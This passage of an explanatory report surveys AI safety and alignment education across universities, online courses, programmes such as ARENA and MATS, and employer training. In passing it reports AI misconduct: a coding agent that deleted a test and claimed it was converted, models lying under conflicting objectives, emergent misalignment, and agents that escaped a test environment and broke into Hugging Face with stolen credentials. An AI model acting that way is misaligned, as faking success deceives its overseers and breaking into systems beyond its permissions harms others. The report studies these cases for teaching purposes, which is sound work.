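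Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) explains that he capped enrolment to keep discussion workable and because computing power was limited. Admission depended partly on "Homework Zero", which applicants from Harvard and MIT had to submit a month before the first class. They replicated a version of emergent misalignment, the effect in Vu's lecture where training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful advice on other subjects. The effect resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the training examples fit both a narrow lesson (write bad code) and a broad one (do harm), and the model seems to learn the broad one.

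The head teaching assistant reported that 274 people filled out an interest form. Harvard (2025) recorded 65 students on the course, about 24% of that number. Some of the other 209 probably never submitted the homework, so not all of them were rejected. Applicants who did the homework but were not admitted had still trained a model and seen it go wrong, which is more practice than most required courses offer.

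Each week, students read papers in advance and commented on them online. Each class lasted two and three-quarter hours, and in most weeks a group of about four students presented a small experiment on the topic. The experiment planned for the first week reversed Homework Zero. Students would train a model on the answers of another model with a "good persona", then test it on other material.

The session on 23 October, "Scheming, Reward Hacking & Deception", dealt most directly with faulty objectives. The planned experiment would give a model impossible tasks or conflicting objectives to show how these lead to lying. Anyone who had seen that would probably be less surprised by the coding agent that deleted a test and reported it as converted. The reading list included the research on the agent that ignored the coin. It also included *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper in which a system treats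 its designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the goal itself.

Judging by the timetable, about five of the 13 sessions focused mainly on alignment: the introduction, the training of language models, model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave), reward hacking and interpretability. The rest covered subjects such as security, economics, emotional reliance on chatbots and military uses. No session was mainly about scalable oversight.

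For the midterm assignment, students reproduced a result from one of five papers and added a small twist of their own. The final project was a five-to-ten-page paper and a poster, usually by a group of two to four. The head teaching assistant liked this format because a published result is hard to reproduce but easy for a marker to check. However, a reproduced graph is only indirect evidence of understanding. A student could get one by running a coding agent on the original researchers' code, though the twist makes this harder.

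Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) describes 19 projects, two of which mention reward hacking. In one, students trained a model to be concise. A common reinforcement learning method led to reward hacking, while an alternative avoided it only within a narrow range of settings. In the other, students varied how much reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could do before answering and measured reward hacking, deception and unfaithful reasoning. More reasoning did not consistently make the model behave better or worse. Other students found that language models often relied on invented case law when drafting legal complaints. Others compared ways to stop chatbots from confirming users' delusions, and the best method reduced such responses by 47%. On the five-level scale, the course clearly reaches "assessed".

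### What worked at Harvard

In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), written after the first four classes, Barak wrote that the weekly experiments were going better than he had feared, and that even the failed ones were useful because researchers usually hear only about finished work. He was less sure about the lectures, calling the course a "tasting menu" and worrying that students learned less when classes became too philosophical.

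Some students had the same worry and asked for more technical lectures or problem sets. One advised future students not to expect to learn more machine learning, but to "expect to yap about it for a bit". Only five of the 32 students who rated the course's difficulty found it difficult. Students still gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department average of 3.99. Their lowest rating, 3.59, was for feedback on their work.

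The head teaching assistant recommended starting the final projects more than a month before the deadline and giving credit for the weekly experiments, which had been optional and ungraded. A bigger reservation was that the course probably would not have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn, cared little about grades and could work from vague instructions. A compulsory version would include many students who aren't like that, so it would need clearer assignments and more staff time. The first version already took a great deal of the head assistant's time.

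### Alignment as mathematics at Penn

At the University of Pennsylvania, Roth teaches alignment as a series of mathematical problems in the graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* (CIS 7000), which runs from August to December 2026. The course starts with how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, then turns to training a system on those preferences. The third unit covers calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, so people can safely base decisions on the forecasts. The fourth unit, on oversight, includes debate between AI systems and the off-switch game, in which a robot decides, for example, whether to ask a person before booking a hotel room. The last unit covers when competition between AI systems leads to good results for users.

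In a problem from the first unit, a company asks people to compare three answers, A, B and C. A third of them rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

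RLHF usually reduces such comparisons to one score, r, for each answer. Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a set of slides from the University of Southern California, gives the standard formula for the probability that someone prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For this to equal 2/3, r(A) must be higher than r(B) by ln 2, or about 0.69. By the same reasoning, r(B) must be 0.69 higher than r(C), and r(C) must be 0.69 higher than r(A). This is impossible, because it would make r(A) about 2.08 higher than itself. The closest fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then represents people as indifferent, although all of them have a favourite. Neither more ratings from the same population nor a larger reward model would help.

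Arrow's impossibility theorem, also in the first unit, shows that the difficulty is general. It applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If such a rule puts A above B whenever everybody does, and its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, then it must always copy the ranking of a single person.

One solution is to count how strongly people hold their preferences. Say the first group values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, while the other two groups care less and give their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0. The totals are 11 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, so A wins. But a simple choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly anyone feels, and somebody has to decide that one person's 10 means the same as another's.

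Another option is to stop looking for a single best answer. If a system gives each answer a third of the time, no fixed answer can beat it on average. For example, against A, it ties when it gives A, loses when it gives B, and wins by the same margin when it gives C. Specialists call this a maximal lottery. It might suit questions of taste, but few people would want their medical advice chosen this way.

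Most lessons on proxies assume that a right objective exists and that the developer has failed to measure it. Penn's students learn that a group of people may not have a single ranking to measure. But they could follow this without ever seeing a model exploit its reward, and Harvard's students get more practice with reward exploitation. Some teachers fit a shorter version into a broader course. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, suggests a 50-minute lecture with 20 minutes on Arrow's theorem and a related result, then 10 on what they imply for alignment and RLHF.

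### Courses with easier entry

Stanford's CS120 is for undergraduates and requires less background. The autumn 2024 course began with an optional recap of machine learning, covered reward functions and human preferences in the second week, and ended with scalable oversight (Stanford, 2024). Sessions on fairness, data and "multivalue alignment" covered topics familiar from ethics teaching. Students took weekly quizzes and completed a final project, worth a third of the mark, which could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. This choice makes the course accessible to students who program little, but some could pass without ever testing a model. The course ran again a year later with the same opening sessions (Stanford, 2025).

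The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) is a University of Toronto graduate course with no formal prerequisites, and students elsewhere can join online. One week covers how weaker evaluators can supervise stronger systems, and another covers mathematical models of agents, including when an agent would seek power or accept correction. The grade depends entirely on a final project, ideally one that contributes something new. The institute says the field is unusually open to newcomers because so many basic questions remain unanswered.

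Courses also differ in how they handle systems that don't exist yet. *About This Course* describes an alignment course from winter 2024 whose instructor planned to spend about half of it on idealised models, such as a perfect planner. Real systems will differ from these models, but students can work out exactly how an ideal planner would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

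### How many students these courses reach

At least twelve universities in North America have offered a course devoted to AI safety, alignment or a closely related subject. Besides Harvard, Penn, Stanford and Toronto, they include Cornell, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Massachusetts, Utah, Northwestern and the University of California, San Diego. Some courses are narrow, such as Northwestern's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, a doctoral seminar on problems like the one with answers A, B and C. Others are broad. In *Human-AI Alignment* at Utah, Brown promises to cover how to get AI systems to do what people "actually want them to do". In *AI Alignment* at Massachusetts, Niekum (2026) concentrates on machine learning methods for the same purpose. Phan and colleagues note that students run the Berkeley course themselves.

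At least twelve universities offer such a course, and probably more do. But the eleven American ones on the list equal only about 2% of the 569 institutions that Muzny and colleagues searched for AI degrees, and five times as many would still equal only about a tenth. The classes are also small. Toronto's has room for 60 students, and Harvard taught 65 in a year. If all twelve universities taught 65 a year, they would reach 780 students in total.

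None of the twelve courses appears to be compulsory. Northwestern's counts as a technical elective. At Harvard, 22 students said they took the course as an elective and 14 said it met a requirement of their degree or department, probably as one of several courses they could have chosen. Engineering students at the University of Pennsylvania can meet an ethics requirement without Roth's course by taking *Ethical Algorithm Design*.

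In *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, Geller (2026) reports surging student interest in AI safety and new classes and certificates across the United States, partly in response to incidents in which AI models hacked into systems on their own. However, most of the teaching Geller describes is about security. A course on protecting a company's models from attackers may teach little about why a model would misbehave when no one is attacking it.

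### Whether electives reach the students who need them

Critics often say these courses teach people who are already convinced. Harvard's admission process makes this likely, since applicants had to spend part of their summer on an alignment experiment. In the blog post *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, one of the three student writers mentions helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. Someone who plans to build hiring models and has never thought about proxies is unlikely to apply.

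The class was more mixed than this suggests. Barak found scientists, engineers and law students in it, both undergraduate and graduate. One student had come with an interest in algorithmic bias and privacy, and another wasn't "super crazy about safety" as a line of research. A student who already worries about AI may still not know how to measure reward hacking, and the field needs people who do. Harvard could also have taught many more students without persuading anyone new, since 274 people were interested in 65 places.

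These replies justify the electives as training for specialists, but less so as a way to reach ordinary developers, who don't take them and may get more from one good lecture in a compulsory course. Universities could offer both, and students from the electives could help teach the lecture.

### Instructors with ties to AI companies

Barak discloses his job at OpenAI on the course page and invites students to raise any concerns about it. He has said that he tries to include other points of view, but that he can get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knows its methods best. Of the eleven guest speakers he listed, four worked for OpenAI, four for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and three for research groups outside these companies.

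One student complained that the course took the industry's safety work "as gospel", left too little time to question the guests and discouraged controversy by putting recordings of almost every class on YouTube. But of the 29 students who answered, 27 agreed that they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Students who feel free to speak can still miss the strongest criticism of a company, especially if the speakers who would make it were never invited.

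Such instructors are valuable because they know how companies train and test their models, much of which is unpublished, and can bring in people who do the work. Teaching can also influence the companies. After students wrote their own model specifications in class, Barak said the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to the real one. He also said he would consider it a success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

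Companies can also affect teaching through the tools they provide. In the San Diego course *Safety in Generative AI*, Wang (2025) thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to its Tinker service, which helped make the practical homework possible, and states that this does not influence grading or content. That may well be true of the lectures, but students can only run experiments their tools allow. Ethics courses have similar ties to companies. The required reading for the first week of Penn's ethics course includes an article from Amazon's science blog and another on lessons from Amazon's cloud business.

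Students can allow for an instructor's bias if it is disclosed, but they can't easily allow for a topic that never comes up. The problem is smaller in a course like Roth's, where students can check a proof whoever presents it, although they still have to ask whether its assumptions hold. For more open questions, the debates in Princeton's *AI Safety & Alignment* could help. Students hold two debates about research papers each week, which count for 35% of the grade, and someone who has had to argue against a company's paper in front of the class is less likely to accept the next one uncritically.

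## Online courses, bootcamps and independent safety programmes

Online courses reach far more people than university electives. Harvard taught alignment to 65 students in a year, while the *Deep Learning Specialization*, a series of five online courses led by Andrew Ng, had enrolled 1,003,284 people by October 2026. Independent AI safety programmes cover alignment in much more depth than the popular courses, but they are small, and the most demanding reject most applicants.

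### Misleading metrics in Ng's courses

Ng's courses teach students to distrust their metrics, although he has compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Structuring Machine Learning Projects (Coursera)*, a student's notes on the Deep Learning Specialization from Notes by Lex, gives an example with two image classifiers. The one with a 3% error rate is more likely to show users pornography than the one with a 5% error rate. Ng recommends changing the metric so that it penalises this kind of mistake.

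Suppose two classifiers each sort 1,000 images. Classifier A makes 30 mistakes, 10 of which let pornography through, and classifier B makes 50, none of which do. If all mistakes count equally, A is better. If letting pornography through counts as ten ordinary mistakes, A scores 20 + 100 = 120 and B scores 50, so B is better. B is also better at any other weight above 3.

This is a specification failure and a sensible repair. The repair depends on somebody noticing the pornography, so it helps less with a loophole that nobody has thought of. Ng also teaches "satisficing" metrics, which only have to reach a set level while the developer maximises something else. A developer could reject any classifier that lets through more than one pornographic image in 100,000, then pick the most accurate of the rest, without deciding how many ordinary mistakes one such image is worth. *Machine Learning Yearning*,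 a free book by Ng (2018), has chapters on both ideas.

The lesson on changing metrics takes 11 minutes, according to *Carrying Out Error Analysis*, a Coursera page for the third course in the series. That week ends with a 75-minute quiz in which students make decisions for a bird-recognition project, probably including which metrics to use.

Ng's course for beginners, the *Machine Learning Specialization*, had enrolled 858,172 people by November 2026. It takes 94 hours and replaced an older course that over 4.8 million people have taken since 2012, according to DeepLearning.AI, Ng's education company. In *Advice for applying machine learning*, the slides for one week, Ng shows that a useless program can score higher than a real classifier on a badly chosen metric. The task is to detect a rare disease. Precision is the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share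 of ill patients the program finds. If 2% of patients are ill, a program that tells everybody they are ill has a precision of 0.02 and a recall of 1, which average 0.51. A real classifier with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4 averages only 0.45.

The repair is to combine them as

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

which is low whenever either number is low. The useless program now gets 0.04 and the real classifier 0.44. Students who work through this have seen a faulty score, a way to exploit it and a better score, all in one example. But Ng made the unit optional.

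The same week includes a lecture on fairness, bias and ethics. One slide lists the spread of toxic speech "through optimizing for engagement" as an adverse use of machine learning, alongside deepfakes and fraud. Unlike someone who commits fraud, a company that maximises engagement may not mean to do harm, and the harm comes from its choice of objective. Russell uses almost the same example to explain why objectives go wrong. Students who see it only in a list of misuses could miss that the objective is the problem.

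Ng's advice on preventing harm is more useful for oversight. He advises developers to have a diverse team think about what might go wrong, to audit the system before release, and to monitor it afterwards with a plan for dealing with any harm. A team that followed this advice would have a fair chance of catching the hiring model that copied past managers' prejudices.

A later lecture on the ethical use of recommender systems led at least one student to ask whose wishes a system should follow. In the course forum post *"Ethical use" of recommender systems*, Matthias objected to Ng's advice about filtering out problematic content and asked who decides what counts as misinformation. Another member replied that this was a decision for a company's leadership rather than its developers. Hu asks students a similar question directly in a lecture at Stanford.

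Students reach reinforcement learning in the last of the three courses, *Unsupervised Learning, Recommenders, Reinforcement Learning*, where they train an agent to land a virtual spacecraft. The course has 352,828 people enrolled, about 41% as many as the whole specialization. Anyone who joins one of the courses is automatically enrolled in the specialization, so most people who sign up probably never start the reinforcement learning material.

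### Other general courses

Google's free Machine Learning Crash Course approaches the problem through fairness. Its *Fairness* module teaches students that responsible evaluation takes more than "calculating overall loss metrics", and that they should audit their training data and check predictions for bias. The original version of the module took an hour. The announcement, *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning*, explains that people describing a photo of bananas may not mention their colour. A model trained on such descriptions learns what people mention, which is a proxy for what is in the picture.

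Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free deep learning courses to programmers, has lectured on proxies more directly. *Ethics for Data Science* covers feedback loops, metrics, unintended consequences and software that grades essays. If such software gave marks for long words, students could earn marks by writing nonsense. Thomas also discusses Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. People designed that deception deliberately, but it shows why passing a test doesn't prove good behaviour on the road.

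Full Stack Deep Learning's ethics lecture (2021), from a course on building and running deep learning products, explains the alignment problem by name. It illustrates how a harmless-sounding objective can be disastrous with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligent system that has the goal of making paperclips and eventually turns everything into them. However, the lecture introduces alignment as what "long-term problems" such as human extinction have in common, so students might not connect it with a recommender system they are about to release.

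Short courses on post-training are closer to current practice. *Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhou, 2025) teaches students to detect reward hacking and to red-team a model (deliberately try to make it misbehave). Coursera's *Generative AI Advanced Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has exercises on reward models, which it presents as a way to score the quality of answers and align a model with human preferences. As in many university courses, students could learn to build a reward model without learning to be wary of its scores.

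| Course | What it teaches about objectives and oversight | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning Specialization | When to change a metric; a quiz on project decisions | Explained, and probably assessed, for metrics |
| Machine Learning Specialization | Harm from maximising engagement; audits and monitoring; faulty scores in an optional unit | Mentioned, or explained for those who take the optional unit |
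| Google's crash course | Why overall loss is not enough; checks for bias | Explained, for fairness |
| Thomas's lecture | Metrics, feedback loops, unintended consequences | Explained |
| Full Stack Deep Learning | The alignment problem, as a long-term risk | Explained |
| Zhou's course | Detecting reward hacking; red-teaming | Explained, and probably practised |
| Coursera's fine-tuning course | Building reward models and using RLHF | Mentioned |

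These courses are a hand-picked sample. Some are among the most popular and others stand out for covering alignment, so the sample can't show how common such teaching is. Commercial bootcamps, which sell intensive job training, could cover alignment better or worse.

### Reading groups and short safety courses

Programmes devoted to safety cover the whole subject, including oversight, which the popular courses mostly reduce to audits and monitoring. The largest provider is BlueDot Impact, a non-profit founded in 2022. Its free course, *Technical AI Safety*, takes about 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two or three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material online for two hours with about eight others and an expert. The topics include RLHF, interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and AI control, which means limiting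 the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. A participant's summary, *Technical AI Safety* (2025), also includes the limits of what safety training can achieve. This is useful for people who have learned to think of alignment as a training stage.

People have to apply for the course, but the technical requirements are low. BlueDot Impact recommends its own two-hour introduction to anyone who doesn't know how developers train language models. The course itself is mostly reading and discussion, so it reaches "explained" on the scale. Graduates have priority for a follow-up, the *Technical AI Safety Project*, in which they carry out their own project and can apply for funding for computing.

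Student groups offer something similar with less work. The reading group that MAIA runs at MIT also covers liability law and American export controls.

ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day residential bootcamps in Europe for about 20 people at a time, with separate tracks for technical work and governance. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step into AI safety, such as a BlueDot or university course.

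### Building and research at ARENA and MATS

ARENA, a five-week programme in London, teaches people to build the systems that safety researchers study. After an optional week on neural networks, which includes building GPT-2 from scratch, participants spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and their own project. In the reinforcement learning week, they program agents that learn from rewards and implement RLHF on a language model. In the evaluations week, they build an AI agent and design tests for misalignment and dangerous capabilities. This is the May and June 2026 course, as described in ARENA's impact report.

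The RLHF exercise alone would mostly be practice in raising a score, like Bowdoin's vacuum-cleaner assignment. The evaluations week matters more here, because participants have to decide what bad behaviour would look like and how to detect it. Their average self-rated confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. But they often found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and felt they could have learned much of the material on their own. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, and only one of the 26 chose that week as their favourite. Scalable oversight was among the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add.

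ARENA received 571 applications for this course, and 27 people started it. It selected them using a coding test and interviews. One of its two main criteria was how likely applicants were to work on AI safety rather than AI in general, since the technical skills it teaches are useful for both. It also advertised mainly where people interested in safety would see it. Eight of the 26 who finished were already working in the field or on a fellowship. The curriculum reaches others through programmes such as TARA, which teaches it on 14 Saturdays to students and people with full-time jobs in the Asia-Pacific region.

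MATS, based mainly in Berkeley and London, teaches by apprenticeship. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end. For its Summer 2026 programme, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with projects on subjects such as scalable oversight and detecting deception.

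About 5% of the 2,210 people who completed an application for that summer got an offer. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* explains the procedure. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, and automated grading then helped narrow the field to about 600, whom mentors ranked. For experimental research, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

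with research skills multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants have the same technical and soft skills. One scores 9 out of 10 for research in a distant field, and the other scores 6 for research on the subject itself. After the adjustment they have 5.4 and 6, so the weaker researcher ranks higher. This may be sensible for a programme that lasts only three months, but it favours people who are already close to the field. The score is also a proxy for how good a safety researcher someone will become, and MATS has been checking how well its selection worked.

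| Programme | Time | Main activity | People | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's technical course | 30 hours | Reading and discussion | Over 10,000 since 2022, in all its courses | Explained |
| ML4Good | 9 days | Intensive classes | About 20 per camp | Explained or practised, depending on the track |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Programming and a project | 26 finished in June 2026 | Practised |
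| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | Supervised research | 120 planned for summer 2026 | Practised |

### How far each kind of programme reaches

BlueDot Impact and Ng's current beginners' course, the Machine Learning Specialization, provide a fair comparison because both date from 2022. TechRepublic's *Coursera releases updated Machine Learning Specialization course* (2022) reported the course's launch that July. By November 2026, the Specialization had enrolled about 860,000 people, compared with the 10,000 whom BlueDot Impact says it has trained. Many people who enrol in a free or cheap online course never finish it, but even if only one in 20 finished the Specialization, that would be about 43,000 people. BlueDot Impact's figure also includes people who took courses on governance and biosecurity. An undated description by BlueDot Impact gives a total of over 5,000, but it is probably older, since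 it also reports about half as much money raised.

The most intensive programmes are smaller still. ARENA taught 27 people in autumn 2025, 29 in early 2026 and 26 that summer, or 82 in ten months. MATS is expanding to three cohorts a year, which would make 360 fellows a year if each cohort were as large as the one in summer 2026. MATS could hardly grow to the size of an online course, because it offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing, whereas Coursera charges students $49 a month.

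If everyone enrolled in the Deep Learning Specialization watched the 11-minute lesson on changing metrics, they would spend about 184,000 hours on it in total. BlueDot Impact's courses take 25 to 40 hours each, so 10,000 people would spend at least 250,000 hours on them. One short lesson in a popular course can therefore add up to nearly as much total teaching time as several years of a specialist programme, although each student gets very little.

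The specialist programmes are small partly because they have a different purpose. BlueDot Impact wants to build a workforce for a field in which only two or three thousand people work full-time, according to its October 2026 interview with co-founder Dewi Erwan. Its course page is aimed at engineers who already "can see that safety matters". An engineer who doesn't see this yet is more likely to take one of Ng's courses, and could finish the beginners' course without taking the optional unit on faulty scores.

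## What employers teach new machine learning staff

Engineers who did not study how a system can score well on the wrong objective before their first job could still learn about it at work. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all publicly described their staff training. The compulsory parts seem to cover mostly security, privacy, business conduct and the company's own risk policies. None of the four descriptions mentions systems that score well on the wrong objective, though Microsoft runs workshops that cover part of oversight.

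### Who takes the training and what it contains

Microsoft gives the most detail about its training. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, its broadest course is "Trust Code", which teaches the company's standards of business conduct. Responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics in the latest edition, and 99% of employees have completed it. Microsoft also has required and optional courses for particular groups, such as engineers, salespeople and lawyers, and in 2026 it introduced learning paths for different roles. Since January, its programme for machine learning and data science staff has held more than 45 sessions related to responsible AI, with over 4,000 attendees, though people who went to several sessions may be counted more than once.

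The most technical teaching Microsoft describes is a series of workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which drew more than 3,000 engineers. Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could fail or how someone could abuse it.

The other three companies described their training in April 2025, in a questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. One question is whether relevant staff receive training on governance policies and risk management. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists onboarding in security, privacy and acceptable use, annual compliance refreshers for all staff, and practical guidance on applying policies for people who develop and release products. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that all staff read and acknowledge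 the security and privacy policies when they join and every year after. New staff also learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models' capabilities are.

Google (2025) said that its teams learn about general and "machine-learning-specific safety and security practices", as well as its AI Principles. It didn't specify which teams, or describe training at Google DeepMind separately. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) covers governance, testing and research, but not staff training.

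| Training | Who takes it | Content | Published measure | Connection to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Trust Code | Employees across the company | Business conduct, including responsible AI | 99% completed it | None described |
| Microsoft: agent workshops | More than 3,000 engineers | How agents can fail or be abused | Attendance | Part of oversight |
| Google | "Our teams" | Machine learning safety and security; AI Principles | None | Possible, under "safety" |
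| OpenAI | New hires; all staff annually; some by role | Security, privacy, acceptable use, compliance | None | None described |
| Anthropic | All staff | Security, privacy, Responsible Scaling Policy | None | Possible, through the policy |

These answers are weak evidence about what the companies leave out of onboarding. The question was about governance and risk management, and Google and Anthropic each answered it in two sentences. A company could spend a week teaching new researchers about reward hacking and have no reason to mention it in its answer. The answers are also more than a year and a half old, so onboarding may well have changed.

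OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* found that participating organisations generally include staff training in their governance efforts. But participation is voluntary, and the first round produced only 25 reports, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, so the reports can't show what is normal across the industry. A start-up that doesn't train its new engineers, for example, probably wouldn't take part.

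### What a completion rate measures

Microsoft's 99% shows that nearly everyone finished the course. It is a proxy for what the company presumably wants, which is staff who recognise a problem and know what to do about it. Suppose 100 engineers take one course, another 100 take a different one, and 99 finish each. The completion rates would be the same even if 80 engineers from the first course could look at a metric and explain how a model might exploit it, and only 10 from the second could.

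The figure can also hardly rise any further. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training* reported the same percentage from the company's first annual report, two editions earlier. Microsoft could have made the course much better or worse since then without changing the figure.

A company that needs everyone to know where to report a problem has good reason to count who has taken the course. But to find out whether its engineers understand specification failure, it would have to test them, for example by showing them a scoring rule and asking how a system could satisfy it without doing the job. On the five-level scale, a course with such a test would rate "assessed" rather than "explained".

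### How close the content comes to alignment

Microsoft's workshops teach engineers to look for risks such as an agent misusing its tools, gaining permissions it shouldn't have, or acting on false information someone planted in its memory. Some of these risks come from outside attackers, but an agent can also misuse a tool with no attacker involved.

The coding agent that deleted a test and then reported it as converted shows what threat modelling can miss. An engineer who had done threat modelling might have asked what the agent could delete and who would notice, and then required approval before it removed a test. That is good oversight and would have caught the deletion, but it wouldn't necessarily lead the engineer to ask whether training had rewarded the agent for appearing to succeed, or what the agent might do instead once it could no longer delete tests without approval.

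Engineers can also learn from the tools they use. Microsoft has released ASSERT, a framework that turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into repeatable tests. Someone has to write that description, which gives them practice in specifying what the system should and shouldn't do. But the tests cover only what the writer thought of. An engineer who wrote "collect the coin" and tested the agent only on levels with the coin at the end would have seen the agent pass, even if it had only learned to go to the end.

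Microsoft researchers have identified gaps in the validity of widely used red-teaming metrics and of evaluations in which one AI system judges another's output. They warned that these gaps can lead to unreliable conclusions about whether a system is safe. The findings would make a good lesson on proxies for anyone who runs evaluations, but Microsoft doesn't say whether its new learning paths include them.

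Google also has specialists who know the subject well. Its *Progress Report* describes a separate AI model that reviews what an agent in the Chrome browser proposes to do and vetoes actions that don't match the user's intent. The agent also needs a person's confirmation to make payments or post on social media. The company's researchers have studied how misaligned systems might deceive people. But an engineer on another team, who tunes a recommender system to increase viewing time, may have learned nothing about oversight.

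Anthropic's onboarding is unusual because it teaches every employee about a policy on dangerous AI capabilities. That should help staff understand why the company might delay a release. However, they could know which capabilities require stronger safeguards without knowing how a reward model comes to reward flattery.

### The AI literacy duty in European law

Article 4 of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal reason to train staff. The version that took effect in February 2025 required companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, "to their best extent", sufficient AI literacy among staff who operate or use them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that it and national governments encourage companies to do this instead of requiring it.

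The 2025 version set no syllabus, minimum hours or exam. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the risks of AI and the harm it can cause. A company could cover that with an hour on privacy, bias and chatbots that make things up, which might be enough for an office worker who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

Developers arguably need more. Article 4 required companies to consider people's technical knowledge and the context in which they would use a system. For someone who chooses the training target of a hiring model, sufficient literacy could plausibly include knowing that past managers' choices are a proxy for ability. But the law left this judgement largely to companies, and they would have less reason to make it carefully if literacy were encouraged rather than required.

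Legal pressure also affects the procedures that staff follow. Microsoft says it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while revising its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI products. Engineers who follow such rules will document risks and run the required tests, whether or not anyone has explained why.

### The White House accord

American companies have made a more specific commitment, but it does not concern staff training. In September 2026 they signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates for implementing it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the six companies at the December meeting. By 31 December 2026, each is to set up a safety team and appoint an outside auditor to check its models. By then, they are also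 to announce a process for introducing controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

OpenAI disclosed in July that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The agents used stolen login details to look for information they needed for a task. An engineer who had learned only to protect systems from outside attackers might not have expected the company's own agents to be the intruders.

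The accord is nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The published milestones cover teams, auditors, controls and board reviews, but not staff training. Companies will still need people who understand alignment to fill the internal teams, which could increase demand for graduates of programmes such as ARENA and MATS.

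A safety team could help or hinder other staff in learning about alignment. A team that explains its findings to product engineers would teach them through real cases. But engineers could also conclude that alignment is the safety team's job, the kind of division of labour that Russell and Kumar both criticise.

### Whether staff follow training or incentives

The main objection to workplace training is that people do what their employer rewards, even when they have been taught otherwise. An engineer may know that a metric is faulty and say nothing because the product is about to launch.

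A simple model shows when this objection holds. Suppose an engineer sees a surprisingly good score and could investigate whether the model has found a loophole. Investigating costs the engineer 5 units of time and goodwill. If there is a loophole, the engineer gets credit worth c for finding it. With p as the engineer's estimate of the chance of a loophole, investigating is worthwhile if

p × c > 5

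Suppose an untrained engineer puts the chance at 10%, and one who has studied reward hacking puts it at 40%. If the credit is worth 10, their expected gains are 1 and 4, so neither investigates and the training makes no difference. If the credit is worth 30, the gains are 3 and 12, and only the trained engineer investigates. If it is worth 60, the gains are 6 and 24, and both investigate.

The objection is therefore right about companies that give almost no credit for finding problems. Training also adds little where the credit is very large, but between these extremes it can determine whether anyone looks for problems. The model leaves out professional pride and conscience, which would make finding a fault worth more to the engineer, and which training might also strengthen. It also assumes that training makes the engineer's estimate more accurate, whereas a course that made people suspect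 loopholes everywhere would waste a lot of time.

Companies can depend less on individual engineers by requiring a review before release. Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through such reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the system directs them to the relevant requirements. Products that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities get a further review. A hiring model would presumably get this further review even if its developers didn't know about proxies. Reviewers with enough knowledge could then ask what the model had learned to predict.

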